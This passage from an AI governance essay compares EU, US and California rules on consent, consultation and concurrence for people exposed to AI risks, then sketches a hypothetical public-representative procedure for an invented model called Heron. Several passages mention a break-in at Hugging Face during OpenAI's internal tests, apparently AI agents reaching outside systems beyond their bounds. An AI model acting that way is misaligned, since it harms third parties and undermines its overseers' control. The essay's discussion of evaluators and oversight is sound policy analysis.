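In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Before then, companies could run these tests only on systems that were high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring software, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained at the time. They can now also test AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. For other products, including cars, trains and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets national governments decide whether to allow tests.

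Tests under Article 60a still require participants' consent, but governments don't have to require that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because nobody can reverse a collision. A passenger in a self-driving test car would have to agree to the test, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it probably would not count as a participant. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on real-world testing.

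According to a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the Act's general starting date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. That date was 2 August 2026, so the consent rule should have applied since then.

It would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing what its models could do, not trying out a hiring or policing product on volunteers, and Hugging Face did not take part in the test.

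### Notice once a system is in use

The requirement for consent ends with the test. When an employer starts using a high-risk system at work, Article 26(7) requires it only to "inform workers' representatives and the affected workers" beforehand. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have made employers consult the representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement", which is fairly close to concurrence.

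Some national laws go further. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. If the hospital were German and its agent recorded how fast each clerk worked, the clerks would have a representative with real bargaining power, but the patients would have no such representative.

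For people outside the workplace, Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must list the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups could suffer and what they will do if those harms occur, then send the results to the authority.

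A concurrence rule would need a similar list of exposed parties, but the organization can write this one without speaking to anyone on it. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate. Parliament's draft would have required most organizations to involve these representatives as far as possible and to allow six weeks for responses.

Neither duty applies yet. Both belong to the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The EU blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation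 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the changes as preserving the level of protection. That may be true of the final rules, but a worker whose employer starts using a stand-alone system now can go another year without the notice that the original law would have required.

The Act does give third parties one power, which is to complain to the authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act (Article 85). Anyone can do this, including a glove supplier or a person in another country, and the authority has to take the complaint into account. But the complaint has to be about a breach of the Act, and someone could reasonably object to a risk that doesn't involve one. The authority can order a company to fix a lawful system that turns out to be dangerous (Article 82), but the people in danger can't make the authority do so.

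### Who accepts systemic risk under the European code

The largest risks that Russell and others warn about come mainly from general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The AI Act has placed separate duties on the developers of these models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Each signatory sets its own criteria for when such a risk is acceptable, assesses its model against them, and should go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

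The company must also say whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence that decision, but it may answer that they don't. The code usefully makes a company write down how it accepts risk, but the company still decides whether to accept it, as it does under the voluntary frameworks of the three American developers.

The Commission can check the result by demanding documents and testing a model itself. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a risk. Civil society groups have some of the seats on an advisory forum, which must meet at least twice a year. None of these bodies has to agree before a company releases a model, and the Commission chooses the members of both the panel and the forum.

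### American agencies go from consulting to accepting comments

US rules for federal agencies' use of AI used to give the public more than they do now. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under the memorandum, agencies "must consult affected communities" about AI that could affect people's rights, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply.

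Agencies had to use the feedback in their decisions. If they concluded from it that the AI would do more harm than good, they "should not use the AI". The agency made that judgment, so this was ordinary consultation. Individuals had a stronger right, because agencies had to let them opt out and deal with a person instead where practicable. An agency could waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency undue hardship.

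The duty to consult covered AI that affected people's rights but not AI that threatened only their safety. An agency that used AI to control a water treatment plant, for example, did not have to consult local residents, even though OMB considered them possible stakeholders.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025 with OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The heading of the relevant paragraph still begins with "Consult", but agencies now have to "provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback" only "where appropriate". An agency could meet this requirement with a web form that few people find.

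OMB still recommends public hearings and other ways of asking people for their views, but it no longer lists outreach to federal labor unions. It also dropped the general right to opt out, except in pilot programs, where people should be able to opt in and out when possible. People harmed by a decision should still get a human review and a chance to appeal.

The new memorandum is broader in one respect. It combines rights and safety in a single "high-impact" category, so residents near the water plant, who were previously owed nothing, might now get a feedback form.

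M-25-21 also requires an official to sign for the risk, though nobody signs on behalf of the people exposed to it. Before signing, the official must see comments on the assessment from a reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the system. Many private companies do less. But OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, while under MIL-STD-882E the most senior officials decide whether to accept the worst ones.

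Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and got widely varying answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems, including ones that help doctors review colonoscopies. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents photograph people and identify them with an app called Mobile Fortify, had not published an update. The Department of Energy had removed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant from the high-impact category, which freed them from the requirements. That may well be right for an office assistant, but the agency that wants to use the AI also decides whether it is high-impact, just as the Arnold test center chooses its own risk matrix.

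The high-impact category shrank again in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. The office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the AI's work and adopts it, the AI is generally not the main basis for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates can still have a large effect on who gets the job. Officials may never look closely enough at an applicant the software ranks last to disagree with the ranking, and the agency no longer has to offer that applicant even a feedback form.

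OMB has since created another channel for complaints, but this one is for agency users. Under a December 2025 memorandum on political bias in language models, they can report outputs that break the memorandum's principles, as Government Executive (2025) reported.

### San Francisco and the robotaxis

San Francisco's robotaxis provide probably the best example of a public body trying to speak for people exposed to AI. In 2023 two companies, Cruise and Waymo, wanted to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Passengers could choose whether to ride, but pedestrians, cyclists and firefighters would have to share the streets with the cars.

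In California, two state agencies make this decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars to use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints, decides whether they can carry paying passengers. A city can file a protest but has no vote.

San Francisco protested. Its transportation agencies complained that stalled cars were blocking traffic and buses, and its fire department had recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. The city asked the commission to let the service grow in steps and to collect better data on the cars' performance, but it did not ask for a ban.

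On 10 August 2023, after about six hours of public comment, the commission approved both companies' requests by three votes to one. One of the three commissioners in favor had worked as a lawyer for Cruise. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, leaving her seriously injured. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

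The crash only partly supported the city's case, because a human driver caused the first impact and the city had mainly complained about cars blocking streets and fire engines. Waymo, which the commission approved at the same meeting, has kept operating, and its published crash data suggest that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. A city veto of both companies might have prevented the terrible injury in this crash but allowed others by leaving more trips to human drivers.

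But San Francisco had asked for slower growth and better data, which is less than a veto. The Marine command won a similar kind of condition when it got a gas alarm fitted to the armored vehicle. The commission could turn down San Francisco's conditions because it didn't need the city's agreement.

California cities have gained a little since then. Under a 2024 law, police have been able since July 2026 to give a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order the cars to clear an area. Another 2024 bill, which would have given cities power over robotaxi service, failed. Cities can still protest to the commission. Local governments around San Francisco and Los Angeles did so when Waymo applied to expand, but the state approved the expansion in March 2024.

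The main exception is land that a city owns. Waymo could not pick up passengers at San Francisco International Airport without a permit from the airport, which belongs to the city. When the airport granted one in September 2025, it required the company to start with tests and expand in phases. The city thus got roughly the gradual rollout at the airport that it had failed to get on its streets. Requiring an owner's permission gives the owner a strong say, but it doesn't give pedestrians one, because they don't own the streets they cross.

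### What the bills in Congress would add

The most ambitious federal bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar presented the bill on 23 September.

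Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

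Under the approval requirement, a chief executive could no longer accept the risk of a release alone. But the new department would be a regulator, answering to the public only through the president and Congress. A president who wanted faster AI could appoint someone to approve nearly everything. Under the ban, nobody could authorize superintelligence, however many people agreed to it. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, would lift its ban if scientists and the public were satisfied.

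After the pause, the approval requirement would apply to deployment, so the department would need separate rules for internal tests like the ones that reached Hugging Face.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll that supporters of the bill can cite. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68 percent backed the bill. The result came out on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors presented the bill, so respondents saw only a short description of a pause and a ban and could not have weighed the prison terms or the details of the new department. Still, 68 percent is well within the range of the five national polls that Hendrix compared, and it would be hard to argue that the public wants the companies to go faster.

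The bill has little chance in the current Congress, which Republicans control, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would not let the department block a system because of a bad result. The tests would give Congress, and perhaps the public, much better evidence about the risks.

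Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would instead let an AI company ask for a temporary exemption from federal regulations that stood in its way. The company would have to describe the risks the public would face and how it would reduce them, and government officials would decide whether the exemption was worth those risks. Neither bill would require agreement from anyone who represents the people exposed.

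### Whether any of these rules amounts to concurrence

None of these rules gives third parties a power equal to concurrence. German works councils have something like it for employees, and San Francisco has it as the owner of an airport. The Sanders and Casar bill would come closest for the general public, because a department's refusal would block a release. But that department would be a regulator, not a separate representative of the people at risk, and it would have no duty to people abroad.

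| Rule | Who is protected | Kind of say | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, real-world tests (from August 2026) | People who take part | Consent | That person stays out, and the test can continue with others |
| AI Act, workplace notice (from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Workers | Notice | None under the Act |
| German works councils | Employees whom a system can monitor | Concurrence | The employer has to negotiate or go to a conciliation board |
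| AI Act, rights assessment (from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Groups a system is likely to affect | None guaranteed | None |
| EU code of practice (since August 2025) | The public | None guaranteed | None |
| M-24-10 (replaced in April 2025) | People whose rights federal AI could affect | Consultation, plus an opt-out | The agency could continue, but a person could often opt out |
| M-25-21 (since April 2025) | Users and the public | Consultation, where appropriate | The agency can continue |
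| California robotaxi permits | City residents, through their city | Consultation | The state can approve the service anyway |
| San Francisco's airport permit | The airport and people using it | Concurrence by the owner | The cars cannot pick up passengers there |
| Sanders and Casar bill (proposed) | The public, through a federal department | None directly | A refusal by the department would block deployment |
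| Hawley and Blumenthal bill (proposed) | The public | None | None |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | The public | None guaranteed | Officials could grant the exemption anyway |

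## A worked concurrence procedure for one AI release

No AI rule yet gives the public a representative who can refuse a release, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an American company has trained a model called Heron, whose agents will maintain software for electricity companies. Suppose also that Congress has created a full-time public representative whom the company cannot appoint or dismiss. The chief executive needs this representative's agreement before accepting a grave risk to outsiders.

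Heron is invented, and so is every probability, death toll, threshold and deadline given for it below. The military's probability levels and the risk limits for rockets are real.

### When the procedure starts

Heron's worst known hazard is that an agent could install a faulty update at many substations and cut off a region's power during a heat wave. The company's engineers put the chance of this at 1 in 10,000 over Heron's one-year deployment. They expect such an outage would kill 1,000 people, none of whom use Heron.

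Under the Department of Defense's example probability levels, which are not mandatory, anything from one in a million up to one in a thousand is Remote. A mishap that kills people is Catastrophic, and the combination of Remote and Catastrophic makes Heron's risk Serious, so the company needs concurrence.

Heron would meet the individual risk limit for rocket launches but exceed the collective one. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is 0.1 expected deaths. Spread over the 340 million people in the United States, that is a risk of about 3 in 10 billion for each person, far below the individual limit of one in a million. But 0.1 is 1,000 times the collective limit of 0.0001 expected casualties. The comparison is rough because a launch is over quickly and Heron would run for a year, but even one day's share of Heron's risk is nearly three times the collective limit.

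If the engineers revise the probability to 1 in 2 million, the mishap becomes Improbable and the risk Medium. The chief executive then no longer needs anyone's agreement, even if the mishap would kill everyone in the country.

| Invented hazard, over one year | Expected deaths | Military risk level | Average risk per person | Compared with the collective limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of 1 death | 0.0001 | Serious | 3 in 10 trillion | Equal to it |
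| 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.1 | Serious | 3 in 10 billion | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 2 million chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.0005 | Medium | 1.5 in a trillion | 5 times |
| 1 in 2 million chance of 340 million deaths | 170 | Medium | 1 in 2 million | 1.7 million times |

The military table requires concurrence for a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death but not for a 1 in 2 million chance of 340 million deaths. The individual limit permits all four hazards. Only the collective limit distinguishes a small accident from an enormous one, but it is so strict that the risk from a popular kitchen knife would probably exceed it.

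The military rating also depends on the unit of time. The standard lets a program measure probability per flight hour, per year of service or over the life of an item, as long as it documents the definition. If Heron's engineers measured the 1 in 10,000 risk per day, it would be about 1 in 3.7 million, which is Improbable. They could also split one hazard into several. Twenty hazards at 1 in 2 million would each be rated Improbable, but together they add up to about 1 in 100,000, which is Remote. A rule for Heron should therefore fix the period as the whole deployment and add related hazards together.

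A harder problem is that nobody can yet tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident from a 1 in 2 million chance. The engineers' choice between those figures would decide whether anyone asked the public's representative to concur.

Congress could require the procedure when the expected deaths from large accidents pass a threshold, such as 0.01 over the deployment. Counting only accidents that could kill at least 100 people would exclude the knives. The procedure would apply to Heron if the probability of its accident were 1 in 10,000, and to a release with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone in the country. But someone would still have to estimate the probability, and a developer that wants to avoid the procedure has a reason to choose a low estimate.

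Alternatively, the procedure could start whenever outside evaluators find that a model is capable of causing an accident on that scale, however unlikely they think such an accident is. This avoids the arithmetic, but the procedure would then apply to some models that are very unlikely to hurt anyone, and evaluators may disagree about what a model can do.

For now, capability seems a better trigger than expected deaths. The trigger only determines whether the representative gets to examine the model, so a false alarm adds a few weeks of review, whereas missing a dangerous model leaves nobody able to object. The estimate of expected deaths still belongs in the evidence, where the representative can argue about it.

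The break-in at Hugging Face happened during tests, so the company should ask for agreement before the first test in which Heron's agents can reach outside systems, and again before release.

### What goes into the evidence file

The military's hazard log is a good model for the file that the representative would read. Heron's file would contain:

- each hazard, the accident it could cause and the people it could hurt, including people abroad
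- the highest and lowest probabilities that engineers and evaluators find credible
- every safeguard the engineers considered, including those they rejected, and what each would cost
- test results for the safeguards they chose
- objections from employees who disagree with the assessment
- what people would lose if the release came later
- earlier agreements, refusals and conditions, with the version of Heron that each one covered

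The rejected safeguards may be the most useful entry. The military log must list both the safeguards engineers identified and the ones they selected, so a reader can work out which ones they rejected. Suppose Heron's engineers considered staggering its updates so that no more than 5 percent of substations change on any one day, but rejected the idea because customers wanted faster updates. Staggering would have cut the worst case from 1,000 deaths to 20. A representative who saw only the finished design might never think to ask for it.

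The developer could write the file, since it knows Heron best and can start early. But it also wants to release the model, and could describe a weak test as a strong one without technically lying. Outside evaluators would have less reason to do that, but they would need time to learn the system and could miss things that any engineer on the project knows.

For Heron, the developer would write the file, and evaluators would attach a review that the developer could not edit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, already does something similar for Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on evidence including a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public copy omits, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences.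 A representative could use a record like that to see which claims changed after somebody questioned them.

### Who may speak to the representative

A file omits whatever its writers did not think of, so the representative also needs to question the people who built Heron. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies were working out how freely outsiders could question their staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted Anthropic's evaluators to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that their access would be permanent.

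Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is helpful, but bank supervisors work for a regulator, while Anthropic chose its own evaluators. Amodei did call on governments to require the same access at other leading companies.

A broader promise followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that leaders of six companies agreed that developers should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the arrangement. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers represents the people exposed to the risk.

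Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October and was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. If those talks succeed, Hugging Face, which suffered from another developer's test, could examine Anthropic from the inside.

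OpenAI's program started on 16 November with narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week agreement.

Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

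OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the program plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but says it does not meet Altman's September commitment.

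Between the promise and the program, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

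The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

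Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have said publicly. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared, and a company with dangerous technology needs to enforce rules about secrets. But even if OpenAI was entirely right, an engineer who has seen a colleague lose a job after talking to an evaluator may decide to say less, particularly if the rules are unclear.

Heron's developer could let the representative speak only to approved employees. These employees would know which details are secret, and the company could make sure their answers were accurate. Or it could let any employee or contractor contact the representative privately. That would produce more mistaken or malicious complaints, but it would also let the representative hear from an engineer whose objection never got into the file.

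Letting a representative with legal duties speak privately with anyone seems worth the trouble. The law could give employees advance permission to share anything about Heron's hazards with the representative's office, whose staff would face penalties for leaking it. Before the company could dismiss someone over such a conversation, an outside tribunal would decide whether the law protected what they said.

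### Review, decision and deadline

The representative's staff could review Heron from their own office by reading the file and sending questions. This is inexpensive and helps them stay independent of the developer. Or they could work inside the company from the start of training, when a suggestion such as staggered updates is still easy to adopt. They would learn far more, but they might start to see the developer's staff as colleagues and hesitate to disappoint them.

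A sensible compromise would put the evaluators inside and keep the people who decide outside.

The decision could be a plain yes or no, which is easy to understand and prevents later arguments about whether the company met a vague condition. Allowing conditions gives the representative more influence, because the Marine command in the armored vehicle example would probably not have refused the whole test over a gas alarm. Heron's representative would agree to the release on condition that the developer staggers updates. If the chance of an accident stayed at 1 in 10,000, staggering them would cut expected deaths from 0.1 to 0.002. Each condition should name a hazard in the file and a test of whether the developer has met the condition.

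Suppose the representative has 30 days to answer, starting when the evaluators confirm that the file is complete. The law then needs a rule for what happens if no answer comes by day 30. Treating silence as agreement would keep a slow office from blocking a useful product, but it would also let a developer get concurrence just because the office was short of staff or had to review five models at once. Before a first release, silence should probably count as refusal, since nobody is yet exposed to Heron or depends on it.

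### What the public gets to read

The company could publish the file and the decision before release. Hospitals near a substation would have time to check their generators, and an independent engineer might find an error while it still mattered. But the file may describe a flaw that an attacker could use, and publishing after release would allow time to repair it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors ask for such a delay.

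The procedure can combine these options by separating the decision from the technical details. Before Heron's release, the representative would publish the decision, the reasons, the conditions and the estimated range of deaths. Details of an unrepaired flaw could stay secret for up to 60 days. This limit would stop a developer from keeping an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely by leaving the repair unfinished.

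Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a useful rule for deletions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the deletions affect its conclusions. The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, which would suit a public representative less well. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers won't learn what the employee said.

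### After a refusal, and in an emergency

If the representative refuses, the law could let the developer change Heron and ask again any number of times, but allow no other route to release. This would protect outsiders most, though one stubborn official could keep a valuable model off the market permanently. Congress could instead keep the power to override the refusal, as it did with Yucca Mountain, and answer to voters for using it.

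Under either design, whoever refuses should state what change would win their agreement, or say that no change would. Heron's developer could then add staggered updates and return within weeks, which is much better than a public fight in Congress. An override makes most sense when no redesign could win agreement.

Emergencies need a faster route. Suppose hackers begin shutting down power stations in March, before the review is complete, and Heron is the only available model that can find the flaw they are using. The developer could notify the representative and start work unless the representative objects, as under the Air Force's interim procedure. Alternatively, the developer could have to wait for agreement from an on-call deputy, who would have six hours to respond.

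Starting at once might save a hospital that would lose power during those six hours. But a company facing a commercial deadline could call almost any situation an emergency, and the Air Force wrote its procedure for aircraft that crews were already flying. For an unreleased model, a quick agreement beforehand seems fairer. It should name the power companies that may use Heron and expire after seven days.

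If the developer discovers a new hazard after release, it would make sense to notify first and keep Heron running, because switching it off suddenly could itself cause blackouts. In the procedure Forbes described, a user representative's refusal passes the decision to operational commanders, but Heron has none. If the representative objects, the developer would have to shut Heron down in an orderly way, so the file should include a tested shutdown plan.

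### Objections and signs of failure

An independent auditor who reported to Congress on the procedure every year could look for the failure predicted in each of the main practical objections.

If Heron would prevent 1,000 deaths a year by preventing blackouts, a 30-day wait for review would lead to about 82 deaths. The engineers expect only 0.1 deaths from its worst hazard, so on those numbers the review is a mistake, and a representative who ignored them would serve the public badly. The wait would save more lives than it lost only if the true chance of the accident were above about 8 percent and the review removed the danger completely, or if the review uncovered something worse that the engineers had missed.

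The best reply is to start early, so that most of the review happens while the developer is still testing Heron and the 30 days add little or no delay. Amodei lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later and feels the harm of delay personally, but he still argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time well. The auditor should look for finished models that are waiting for release while the representative's office asks no new questions, since that would mean the office is slow rather than careful.

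Rival companies may not seek anyone's concurrence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Landemore and Tang say that the main argument American laboratories and officials use against binding rules is the fear that China will win. Even a company whose leader wants to slow down may not do so. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

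A law that covers every company selling in the United States would remove the domestic part of this problem, because Heron's competitors would face the same 30 days. It would not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes a similar model online. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. A month's review is much easier to defend against this objection than an indefinite ban. The auditor would see signs of trouble if developers started releasing models abroad first, or if they repeatedly justified a risk in their files by saying that a competitor had already created it.

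Companies also object that they can't reveal everything. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power, is commercially sensitive. Those are good reasons to withhold parts of the file from the public, but not from the representative. METR has tried to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see, which is one way to handle the difference. The auditor, who could read both versions of Heron's file, should compare them to see what the company removed. If it removed unfavorable findings more often than favorable ones, it is using secrecy to protect its reputation.

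The developer might capture the representative, so that the office gradually comes to serve the company it is supposed to question. This can happen without bribery, because staff may hope for a job at the developer or depend on it for information they could lose by being difficult. Evaluators can face large temptations too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include cooling-off periods, and a public representative's staff would need them too.

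The auditor could track where the office's staff go when they leave, but a better sign is who revises their probability estimates. If the representative and the developer start with different estimates, and the representative is nearly always the one who changes theirs, somebody should check whether the evidence justified it.

Approval might become routine even if the office stays honest. After 40 releases without a disaster, a tired official may sign the 41st without reading much of it. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened, because developers who expect hard questions will fix many problems before requesting approval. The auditor could count the questions per file, which should not fall toward zero while models become more capable. A more direct test would be to slip in a practice file containing a serious hazard, such as an update system with no working off switch.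 If the representative approved it, the office would need new staff or fewer files.

The last worry is that one group could block the release for everyone. A hundred small rural hospitals might object to Heron because they have weak generators, while millions of people would benefit from fewer blackouts. With a veto, any one hospital could hold out for a payoff, as the neighbors of the proposed plant could. If the representative could ignore the hospitals, they would bear the danger for everyone else's convenience.

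Under Heron's procedure, the hospitals could make the representative answer their objection in writing but could not veto the release. The representative might require the developer to pay for better generators at the hospitals, or keep Heron away from the substations that serve them until the generators are in place. An auditor who found conditions unrelated to any hazard in the file, such as money for a new lobby, would know that someone was using the procedure to bargain for favors. The opposite failure, giving objections too little weight, would show up in the accident reports if the people hurt kept coming from groups whose written objections the representative had dismissed.
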